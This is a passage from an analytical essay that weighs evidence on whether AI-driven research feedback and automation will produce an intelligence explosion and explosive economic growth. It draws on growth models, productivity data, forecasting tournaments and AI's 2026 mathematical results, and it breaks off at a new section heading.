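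Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), expects AI research to change as suddenly as mathematics did. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By autumn 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carried a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI does so well in mathematics because it is persistent, can connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and can practise thousands of times on problems with checkable answers.

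He argues that AI research has the same features. Many untried combinations of known methods may work, and researchers can measure whether a model has improved. He estimates that today's AI works at about ten times human speed, and he expects progress in algorithms to become radically faster once AI matches the best human researchers.

Checking results takes more computing power in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation and near certainty. To check an idea for training large models, researchers may have to train one, because an idea that helps a small model may fail in a large one. AI could still learn a great deal from small experiments, but it would get fewer reliable answers from the same computing power than it does in mathematics.

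Some parts of AI research have no obvious test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction requires similar judgement, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

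These results count against the idea that AI is about to take over all AI research. They are less of a problem for Patel's claim about algorithms, because people could choose the direction while AI tried thousands of improvements. How much that would speed up progress depends on how often people have to choose. AI can do a great deal between choices if they come every few months, but human judgement is the bottleneck if they come every few hours.

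### Why the loop may be too weak

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam argues that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger than it is today to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, but not to surge to superintelligence soon.

A loop sustains itself if each gain leads to another of the same size. On a simple reading of Naam's estimate, each gain now leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large. At one fifth, an improvement of 1% leads to further gains of 0.2%, 0.04% and so on, for a total of 1.25%. A loop of that strength would speed up progress by at most about 25%. METR's later estimate for Anthropic implies a much larger effect, even if AI is responsible for only half of the acceleration.

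Smith summarises Naam's reasons for doubting runaway progress. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, and diminishing returns mean that each increase in AI's abilities speeds up research by less. Keeping up the pace also takes exponentially more money and computing power. In September Naam also said there was no sign of acceleration, but the evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI has since made that claim out of date. His other points still stand. Naam also warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

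The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but according to Smith, they show that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also fitted an economic model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Rising costs alone do not show whether progress would run away, because costs rise at every value of r. A company's spending also includes money for chips to train its final models, which is not research effort in Eth and Davidson's sense. But Garicano and Imas are right to compare progress with its cost, because much of the evidence for an acceleration covers only the pace of progress. A company can speed up for a while by spending more, even if its returns are falling.

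Ege Erdil is among the better-known sceptics of a rapid surge in AI progress. In his discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, his median for the automation of remote work was 40 years away, but he now expects full automation much sooner. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, he gave a median of 2040. He also put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%.

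Smith is agnostic about the loop and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike with or without an explosion. The arithmetic partly supports him. If r = 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months, software efficiency rises a thousandfold in five years without any runaway. But r does affect how much time there is to prepare. With r = 2, the same gain takes 20 months, and more than half of it comes in the last few weeks.

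### Evidence that would decide the question

More data may not resolve this disagreement. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on the subject. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, states that the participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. Some saw the use of AI in research as the start of Good's feedback loop. Others compared it to earlier tools, such as modern programming languages and spreadsheets, which made people more productive without setting off runaway progress.

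CSET explains that the experts started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same result differently. If AI does most of the coding at a company but progress barely speeds up, one expert will conclude that coding was never the bottleneck, while another will say that the speed-up will come when AI takes over the remaining tasks. CSET therefore warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

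CSET still thinks better data would help. Existing benchmarks are insufficient, and most of the useful information comes from companies, which choose what to publish. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much software efficiency has improved with computing power held constant, and how much research effort, by people and by AI, produced that improvement. To test Tadepalli's explanation, they would also need separate figures for the computing power companies use in experiments.

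Anthropic's figures could provide a test in 2027 if AI's share of the company's research rises from 26% to well over half while computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. If progress then speeds up from twice the old pace to three or four times, the feedback loop is probably stronger than Naam estimated. If progress stays at about twice, diminishing returns or the remaining human tasks are cancelling out the extra research.

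## Whether fast progress in AI would mean fast change in the economy

Even a runaway feedback loop in AI research would directly change only one industry. The economy also includes farms, hospitals and building sites, and their output might not grow faster when AI progress speeds up. Many economists who study this question start with long-run history, because growth in world output has sped up enormously before.

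### Separate jumps or one long acceleration

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes economic history as a series of growth modes. In each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a much faster mode takes over.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BCE |
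| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output was actually doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He attributed the gap to a long, gradual transition from farming to industry, which he expected to continue.

Farming and industry each doubled output roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the mode of growth before it. After another jump of that size, output would double every one to two and a half weeks. In Hanson's preferred model, some estimates for the date of the next jump had already passed, and the rest fell between 2067 and 2120. In a later version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. He was right to be cautious, since the economy has made only two such jumps. His preferred model also implied that growth should keep rising as the transition to industry continued. Instead, by Roodman's figures, world output took 19 years to double between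 2000 and 2019.

Roodman fitted a hyperbola to world output, with no separate growth modes. In the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he put its exponent at about b = 0.55, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the last. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

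Both accounts rely on weak data. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, so the early part of the series is really an estimate of population. Roodman also quotes a widely used set of population figures whose compilers jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

In an essay, the researcher Ben Garfinkel rejected the claim that the growth rate has risen in proportion to output, which would make b equal to 1. Roodman replied that any b above zero eventually leads to an explosion. But he found Garfinkel's case for separate jumps plausible, including radiocarbon evidence that farming brought distinct accelerations in different regions. Roodman's own results also fit that view. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. Since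 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

The slow growth of recent decades is stronger evidence against Roodman's curve than against Hanson's modes. Roodman's single curve implies that growth should have kept accelerating, whereas a mode can last a long time before another replaces it. This also means Hanson's account gives less reason to expect explosive growth soon, unless someone can identify what would start the next mode.

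### How machines could restart the acceleration

AI is the leading candidate for making economic growth accelerate again. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then richer families began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer led to a larger population. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that this account can explain both the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and the constant growth of output per person in the leading economies over the past 150.

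If AI and robots could do both ordinary work and research, they could restore the loop, because businesses could spend extra output on more of them without waiting for children to grow up. *The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) describes this as a change from "human-bound" to autonomous innovation.

Suppose that machines need no workers, that each dollar's worth of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, that their owners invest a quarter of output in more machines, and that 5% of machines wear out each year. The growth rate is then

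0.25 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.05, or 5% a year.

This growth continues even if technology does not improve and the population is constant. In today's economy it would fade, because new machines add less and less when there is nobody to operate them. If the machines' own research then doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 15%. A second doubling raises it to 35%, above the 30% that Davidson uses to define explosive growth.

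The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that such results depend on a "knife-edge" assumption. In these models, output is proportional to the stock of machines raised to a power α. If α is exactly 1, growth can continue at the same rate for ever. If α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually slow it, and if α is above 1, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite.

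The objection is right about the distant future but weaker for the next few decades. With α = 0.9, a tenfold increase in machines reduces the output of each machine by only 21%. In the example above, growth would fall from 15% to about 11%, still faster than any large rich country grows today. The result depends much more on the assumption that machines need no workers.

### The slowest part of the work

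The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the best-known case against assuming that fast progress in AI would mean fast change in the economy. They argued that growth may be limited less by what an economy does well than by what is essential and hard to improve. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since developed the idea in *Past Automation and Future AI: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion* (2026).

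Suppose AI can do 90% of the work in producing something, while the other 10% takes as long as before. If AI does its part s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9/s)

The whole job is 5.3 times as fast when s is 10 and 9.2 times as fast when s is 100. As in AI research, it cannot become more than ten times as fast, however fast AI gets.

For a whole economy, a tenfold gain also requires the people whose work AI takes over to move into the remaining 10% of tasks. A hospital that automates its paperwork can't perform ten times as many operations without more surgeons, and its clerks can't quickly become surgeons.

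The limit applies to the level of output, not directly to its growth rate. The table shows the growth that automation would add if the economy reached each limit in 15 or 50 years.

| Share of work that becomes instant | Largest possible gain in output | Yearly growth over 15 years | Yearly growth over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 4.7% |
| 99% | 100 times | 35.9% | 9.6% |

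Bottlenecks rule out endless acceleration, but growth could still be very fast for a time. An economy that automated 90% of its work within 15 years could grow at double-digit rates until it reached the limit set by the remaining work. If the same change took as long as electrification did, it might look like an ordinary boom.

The limit disappears if AI can do everything. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, gives the example of aircraft. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but switching to a drone, which has no pilot, makes it infinite.

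### Nordhaus's tests

The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus put the disagreement in terms of the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between information technology and other inputs is above one, producers keep shifting towards information technology as it gets cheaper, and growth accelerates. If it is below one, the other inputs become bottlenecks, and further improvements in computers eventually add little to growth.

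In one simulation, Nordhaus assumed an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, a constant labour force and technology that made capital 10% more productive each year. After about 70 years, growth became too fast to plot. Almost all income eventually went to the owners of capital, but wages also soared because total income grew faster than labour's share of it shrank.

He then tested whether the American economy was moving in that direction, using data up to about 2015.

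| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result | What he found |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | The elasticity was close to one |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | It had risen by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
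| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive | It was rising slowly |
| Productivity is surging in other industries because of unmeasured gains in computing | Negative | There was no broad surge |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. Even the two positive trends would take about a century or more to reach the levels that accompanied such growth in his simulation, so he concluded that the singularity was not near.

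In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion of the version Nordhaus published in 2021, one reader objected that his tests rely on a relatively small amount of short-term data. Nordhaus also assumed that the two positive trends would continue at their recent pace, but growth accelerates in his own model. His tests can therefore show that a singularity had not begun by 2015, but they are weak evidence about the next hundred years.

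The evidence has changed since then, though not decisively. The boom in data centres has probably made information technology's share of capital rise faster. American productivity growth has also picked up, but economists disagree about why. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's six indicators, using fixed rules to judge how strongly each one points to a takeoff. The lab warns that positive readings would be consistent with explosive growth but would not prove it was coming.

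### Quiggin's knife-edge

The Australian economist John Quiggin had described two similar possible futures, but in terms of demand. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (John Q, 2005), he dismissed much of Kurzweil's book but took seriously Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every two years and so rises about a thousandfold in twenty. In one future, computers would do mostly the same things as before at almost no cost, while the rest of the economy carried on as usual. In the other, digital technology would spread to one industry after another, and each would start to improve as fast as computers. This had already happened in communications, where Quiggin put technical progress at 4% or 5% a year before about 1990 and 70% afterwards.

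If the price of computing fell to a thousandth of its old level, the effect on the economy would depend on the elasticity of demand for computing, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

| Elasticity of demand | Computing that people buy | Total spending on computing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | About 250 times as much | Falls to a quarter |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | Stays the same |
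| 1.2 | About 4,000 times as much | Quadruples |

Computing's share of the economy stays constant only if the elasticity is almost exactly one, so Quiggin also called this case a knife-edge. In 2005 he thought the elasticity was slightly above one. He suggested that it might stay close to one if most problems resemble weather forecasting, where each further improvement in accuracy requires multiplying the computing power. In a fuller version, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), he remained unconvinced that the singularity was near but thought even a small chance of such rapid growth was worth planning for.

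In October, Quiggin republished the review in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), after realising that it already contained the analysis he needed for the debate about AI and growth. In November he added a new introduction, in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), where he asks whether demand for AI will grow fast enough, as it gets cheaper, to pay for the data centres. If superintelligent agents are developed, he expects AI to take over the economy. Otherwise, he expects a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, to change radically, many others to hardly change, and investors to lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome "a bit more plausible" at the moment but says that no one can tell for sure.

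An elasticity slightly above 1 can still mean gradual change. If computing were 2% of the economy, an elasticity of 1.2 would raise its share to about 8% over twenty years, a large change but not a singularity. The elasticity can also change, because AI that can do new kinds of work creates demand that did not exist at any price. Past elasticities are therefore a poor guide if AI's abilities keep growing.

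Nordhaus found little support for an acceleration driven by demand. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share. Slow-improving services therefore took a growing share of spending, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. This slowed total growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Nordhaus also showed that demand alone can't produce unlimited growth, because the economy would at most come to grow as fast as its fastest-improving industry.

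Investors are betting heavily on strong demand. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in capital in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were roughly twice as high. The firms risk bankruptcy if their profits do not grow to match. Wachter and Wachter's model can account for spending on this scale only if it includes a possible boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. This is evidence of investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

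### Why recent models disagree

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, and show that a textbook model can produce explosive economic growth if machines replace labour. But they think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to 10–15%.

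Moll and Imas suggest that people start by considering how much richer they expect to be. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year, which would already be a dramatic change for a rich country. At 16.6% a year, the economy would be ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to be true together:

- Automation is fast and spreads across the whole economy.
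- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and not mainly on things it can't fully automate, such as personal services.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. But they are not independent, because AI that could automate research would probably also be good at automating other work and finding new products to sell. The chance of all five could therefore be well above 3%, though still much lower than the chance of rapid progress in AI alone.

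Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. The bet tests only the more extreme forecasts, because if growth reached 12%, they would win even though their main claim had proved wrong.

The scenarios for American output in 2030 that Clark presented in Bangkok came from Korinek, Jones and colleagues' *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In the mildest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then and the economy grows by 15% a year, while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers matched the middle scenario, in which AI raises output by 8% and reduces cognitive employment by 4%.

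This model and the paper about weak links differ mainly in their assumptions about how much work AI takes over, how soon, and how easily its output can make up for the work that people still do. Charles Jones worked on both, so their opposite results do not come from rival schools of economics. In the extreme scenario, AI automates almost half of cognitive work within a few years. Moll and Imas expect messy jobs, scarce materials and a demand for human contact to make the process much slower.

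The extreme scenario would be easy to recognise because labour's share of income would fall by 15 percentage points by 2030. At the rate Nordhaus measured, the same fall would take about 32 years.

### Adoption, productivity and jobs in 2026

In the United States, many people use AI, but most do not use it much. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (March 2026) cites estimates that the share of people using it rose from about 30% at the end of 2024 to 36% a year later. About 13% of working-age adults used it every day. Generative AI was involved in 5.7% of working hours by mid-2025, up from 4.1% in late 2024.

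The most careful official study is *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists who did most of their analysis in June 2026. The study found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. The clearest economic effects came from building AI, which had sharply raised investment in data centres and the prices of inputs such as memory chips. AI's effect on total productivity growth appeared small. Productivity had picked up recently, but the study attributed this mainly to causes that predated the spread of generative AI.

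Others think American productivity growth doubled in 2025 because AI had entered a "harvest phase", as Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. This view relies on the idea of a J-curve, in which measured productivity first stagnates while firms reorganise around a new technology and then rises as the investment pays off. Ma also quotes Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics, who took rising output and falling employment in information and communications as a sign that AI was making a large contribution.

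AI can probably explain only part of such a rise, judging by the figures on working hours. Between late 2024 and mid-2025, the share of hours involving AI grew by roughly 2.5 percentage points a year. To add 1.5 percentage points to productivity growth, AI would have had to make those extra hours 60% more productive, unless it also greatly improved the hours in which people were already using it. A gain that large may be realistic for programmers but is less likely for people who mostly use AI to draft emails.

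*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that it also matters whether productivity growth comes from more output or fewer hours. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, so it rises by about 3% if output grows by 5% and hours by 2%, or if output grows by 1% and hours fall by 2%. Between 1995 and 2000, American output grew by about 5% a year, well above its norm of 3%. After the financial crisis of 2008–2009, productivity rose mainly because employers cut hours faster than output fell. CSIS finds that the recent figures look more like those from 2009 than those from the late 1990s.

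In *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, Messer (2026) wrote in October that the AI boom had still not shown up in the productivity data. He expects that to remain the case until companies stop using AI mainly to cut costs and start building new things with it.

The evidence on jobs is also weak so far. Carollo and colleagues found small and somewhat mixed effects. Quiggin (2026), in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, examined large layoffs in Australia, some of which employers had blamed on AI. The bank NAB denied that AI was a cause, and it has announced mass layoffs in most years since 2010 while its total workforce has stayed the same. Even so, employment is falling in information industries whose output is growing, which is what economists would expect if AI were starting to replace workers there.

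Official statistics may also miss some of the change. Khanna (2026), in *Now you see it, now you don't*, reports the Nobel laureate Michael Spence's view that AI could bring the biggest economic transformation in history yet barely show up in the data. He may be right about free or better services, which output figures measure poorly. But growth of 15% a year would be hard to miss, because it would require far more goods, buildings and energy, which statisticians already count.

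Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to affect productivity. Steam took about sixty years from when James Watt patented his engine, and electricity took nearly forty. Computers had existed for about forty years when the economist Robert Solow said in 1987 that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains from computers came in the 1990s and, as Quiggin notes, did not last long.

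ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so a delay as long as electricity's would postpone the productivity gains until the early 2060s. AI may well spread faster, since it runs on computers and networks that people already have. But even with a twenty-year delay, productivity figures would look ordinary until the early 2040s. Weak growth over the next few years would therefore be strong evidence against Amodei's forecast but only weak evidence against an eventual transformation.

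## How well AI progress has been predicted

Productivity figures may not settle the argument for decades, but many forecasts of AI's test scores, AI companies' revenues and mathematical discoveries can already be compared with what happened. They test the claim that nobody can foresee AI-driven change. In Bangkok, Clark quoted Vinge's description of the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded". If AI had already reached that point, some recent forecasts should have been far too high and others far too low. Vinge's bolder claim concerns minds well beyond the human level, and nobody can score forecasts about those yet.

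### Scoring a probability

Someone who gives a 30% chance of rain has not made a mistake if it rains, so organisers judge such forecasts by comparing many of them with what happened. Tetlock's tournaments used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the result.

In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. Three years earlier, a group of superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and a group of experts 8.6%. It happened, so the result counts as 1:

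superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

A lower Brier score is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Both groups did very badly on this question, but if AI had fallen short, both would have scored below 0.01. A single miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. The Brier score also understates the difference between the two groups. The experts thought the event almost four times as likely as the other group did, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to prepare for it.

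### The 2022 tournament

Both forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks. Its 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some would be resolved within a few years and others in 2100. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, because they wanted to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds. They also hoped the results of the short-term questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

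By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
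| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so the forecasters made one large mistake that affected all four forecasts. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

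They were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the total was 10,000 tonnes.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants could not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The first rule did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

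The early questions failed to identify trustworthy long-range forecasters, because participants who did well on them were about as worried about catastrophe by 2100 as those who did badly. The answers to the next large batch of questions are due in 2030. One question asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

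### Forecasting a single year

One-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely have been more accurate than three-year forecasts, at least on test scores. In a survey run by the AI Digest, 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

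| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
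| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

FrontierMath scores rose twentyfold, and the median forecast was off by less than one percentage point, though a new OpenAI model had already raised the score to 24% while the survey was still open. Forecasts for the other tests were moderately wrong, some too high and others too low. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI progress has been unpredictable.

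The forecasts in the last two rows look worse. Forecasters predicted about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern. The starting figure for revenue was several months old, which explains some of the error. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

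The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the dangers its models posed. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many respondents had doubted that AI could do much to help a novice make a biological weapon.

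Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups of forecasters over eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Assuming that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to eighteen months would have worked well. Todd had a stake in the answer because he had argued in 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts had also underestimated progress.

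### Surveys with moving dates

Researchers cannot yet score surveys about more distant events, but they can see how the answers change. The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than humans. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presented the first wave. The year by which respondents collectively gave this a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 wave to 2047 in the 2023 wave. The two waves were little more than a year apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT between them.

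The wording of the question made an even larger difference. In the same surveys, the predicted date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap between the two answers in 2023 suggests that respondents had no settled view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection bias and anchoring.

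A single thirteen-year revision could be a sensible response to news, but a long series of revisions in the same direction is harder to defend, because a forecaster who expects to bring a date forward next year should do so now.

The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), co-written by Tetlock, describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. Sixty superforecasters also take part. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both groups also expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040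 than they had expected nine months earlier, and superforecasters had changed their minds more.

In these questions, experts predict what the panel will say, because there is no neutral judge of whether AGI has arrived. The answers are easy to misread. The institute first reported a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. A reader pointed out in a correction on *Introducing LEAP* that experts had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match, and the institute changed its wording.

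In late April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI completed 80% of the time would take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert in a LEAP survey expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a new Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours.

The experts expected growth to continue at an older rate. Their forecast rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means doubling about every 216 days, close to Greenblatt's long-run estimate of 210 days for the version of this measure that requires success half the time. Greenblatt had estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, which would have given 5.6 hours by December. A forecast that extends a trend depends on which period of the trend it uses, and here the recent period gave the better forecast.

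### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a good test of whether people predicted AI's progress, because mathematicians had identified the major open problems long before AI could attempt them. The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and by 2025 people had solved one.

In 2025 LEAP asked how likely AI was to solve one of the others or substantially help solve it. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median forecasts for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The median expert forecast for 2040 was 60%, but Wladawsky-Berger notes that the most confident quarter gave 81% and the least confident quarter gave 30%. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at the beginning of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from a solution.

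Other forecasters expected a longer wait. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) required an AI to solve the problem independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast was December 2035, though only 17 people had answered.

AI had already begun to solve lesser problems. In January 2026 it solved one that Paul Erdős had posed, though some mathematicians thought the solution was close to earlier human work. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Terence Tao said the AI resembled a clever student who had memorised everything without deep understanding. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the model was general-purpose and had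 no special training for mathematics.

By August, the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a March 2025 bet that AI would not be able to write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Expert opinion on the hardest problems had shifted less. In June, Scientific American wrote in its introduction to *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) that new results challenged AI's promise on fluid flow and suggested "a more human path forward".

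The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Millennium problem about them is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that it can. The company's AI had found a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, driven by a smooth outside force, while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI had started on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, and moved most of them to Navier-Stokes when about 100 agents solved a related problem. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the whole effort took 88 hours.

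OpenAI's own researchers were surprised. Noam Brown told reporters, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (*OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, The Pioneer, 2026). Better access to private information would therefore not have been enough to predict the result.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 150-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 17-million-line proof in the proof-checking language Lean, which independent mathematicians verified by computer within a day. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the proof a huge surprise, even after the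 October results.

As recently as July, the Metaculus forecast for when the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved was in the 2040s, and just before the proof was announced it was still about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that many Metaculus forecasters rarely update their answers, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, but nowhere near 2026.

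### A black swan, a missed trend or an early arrival

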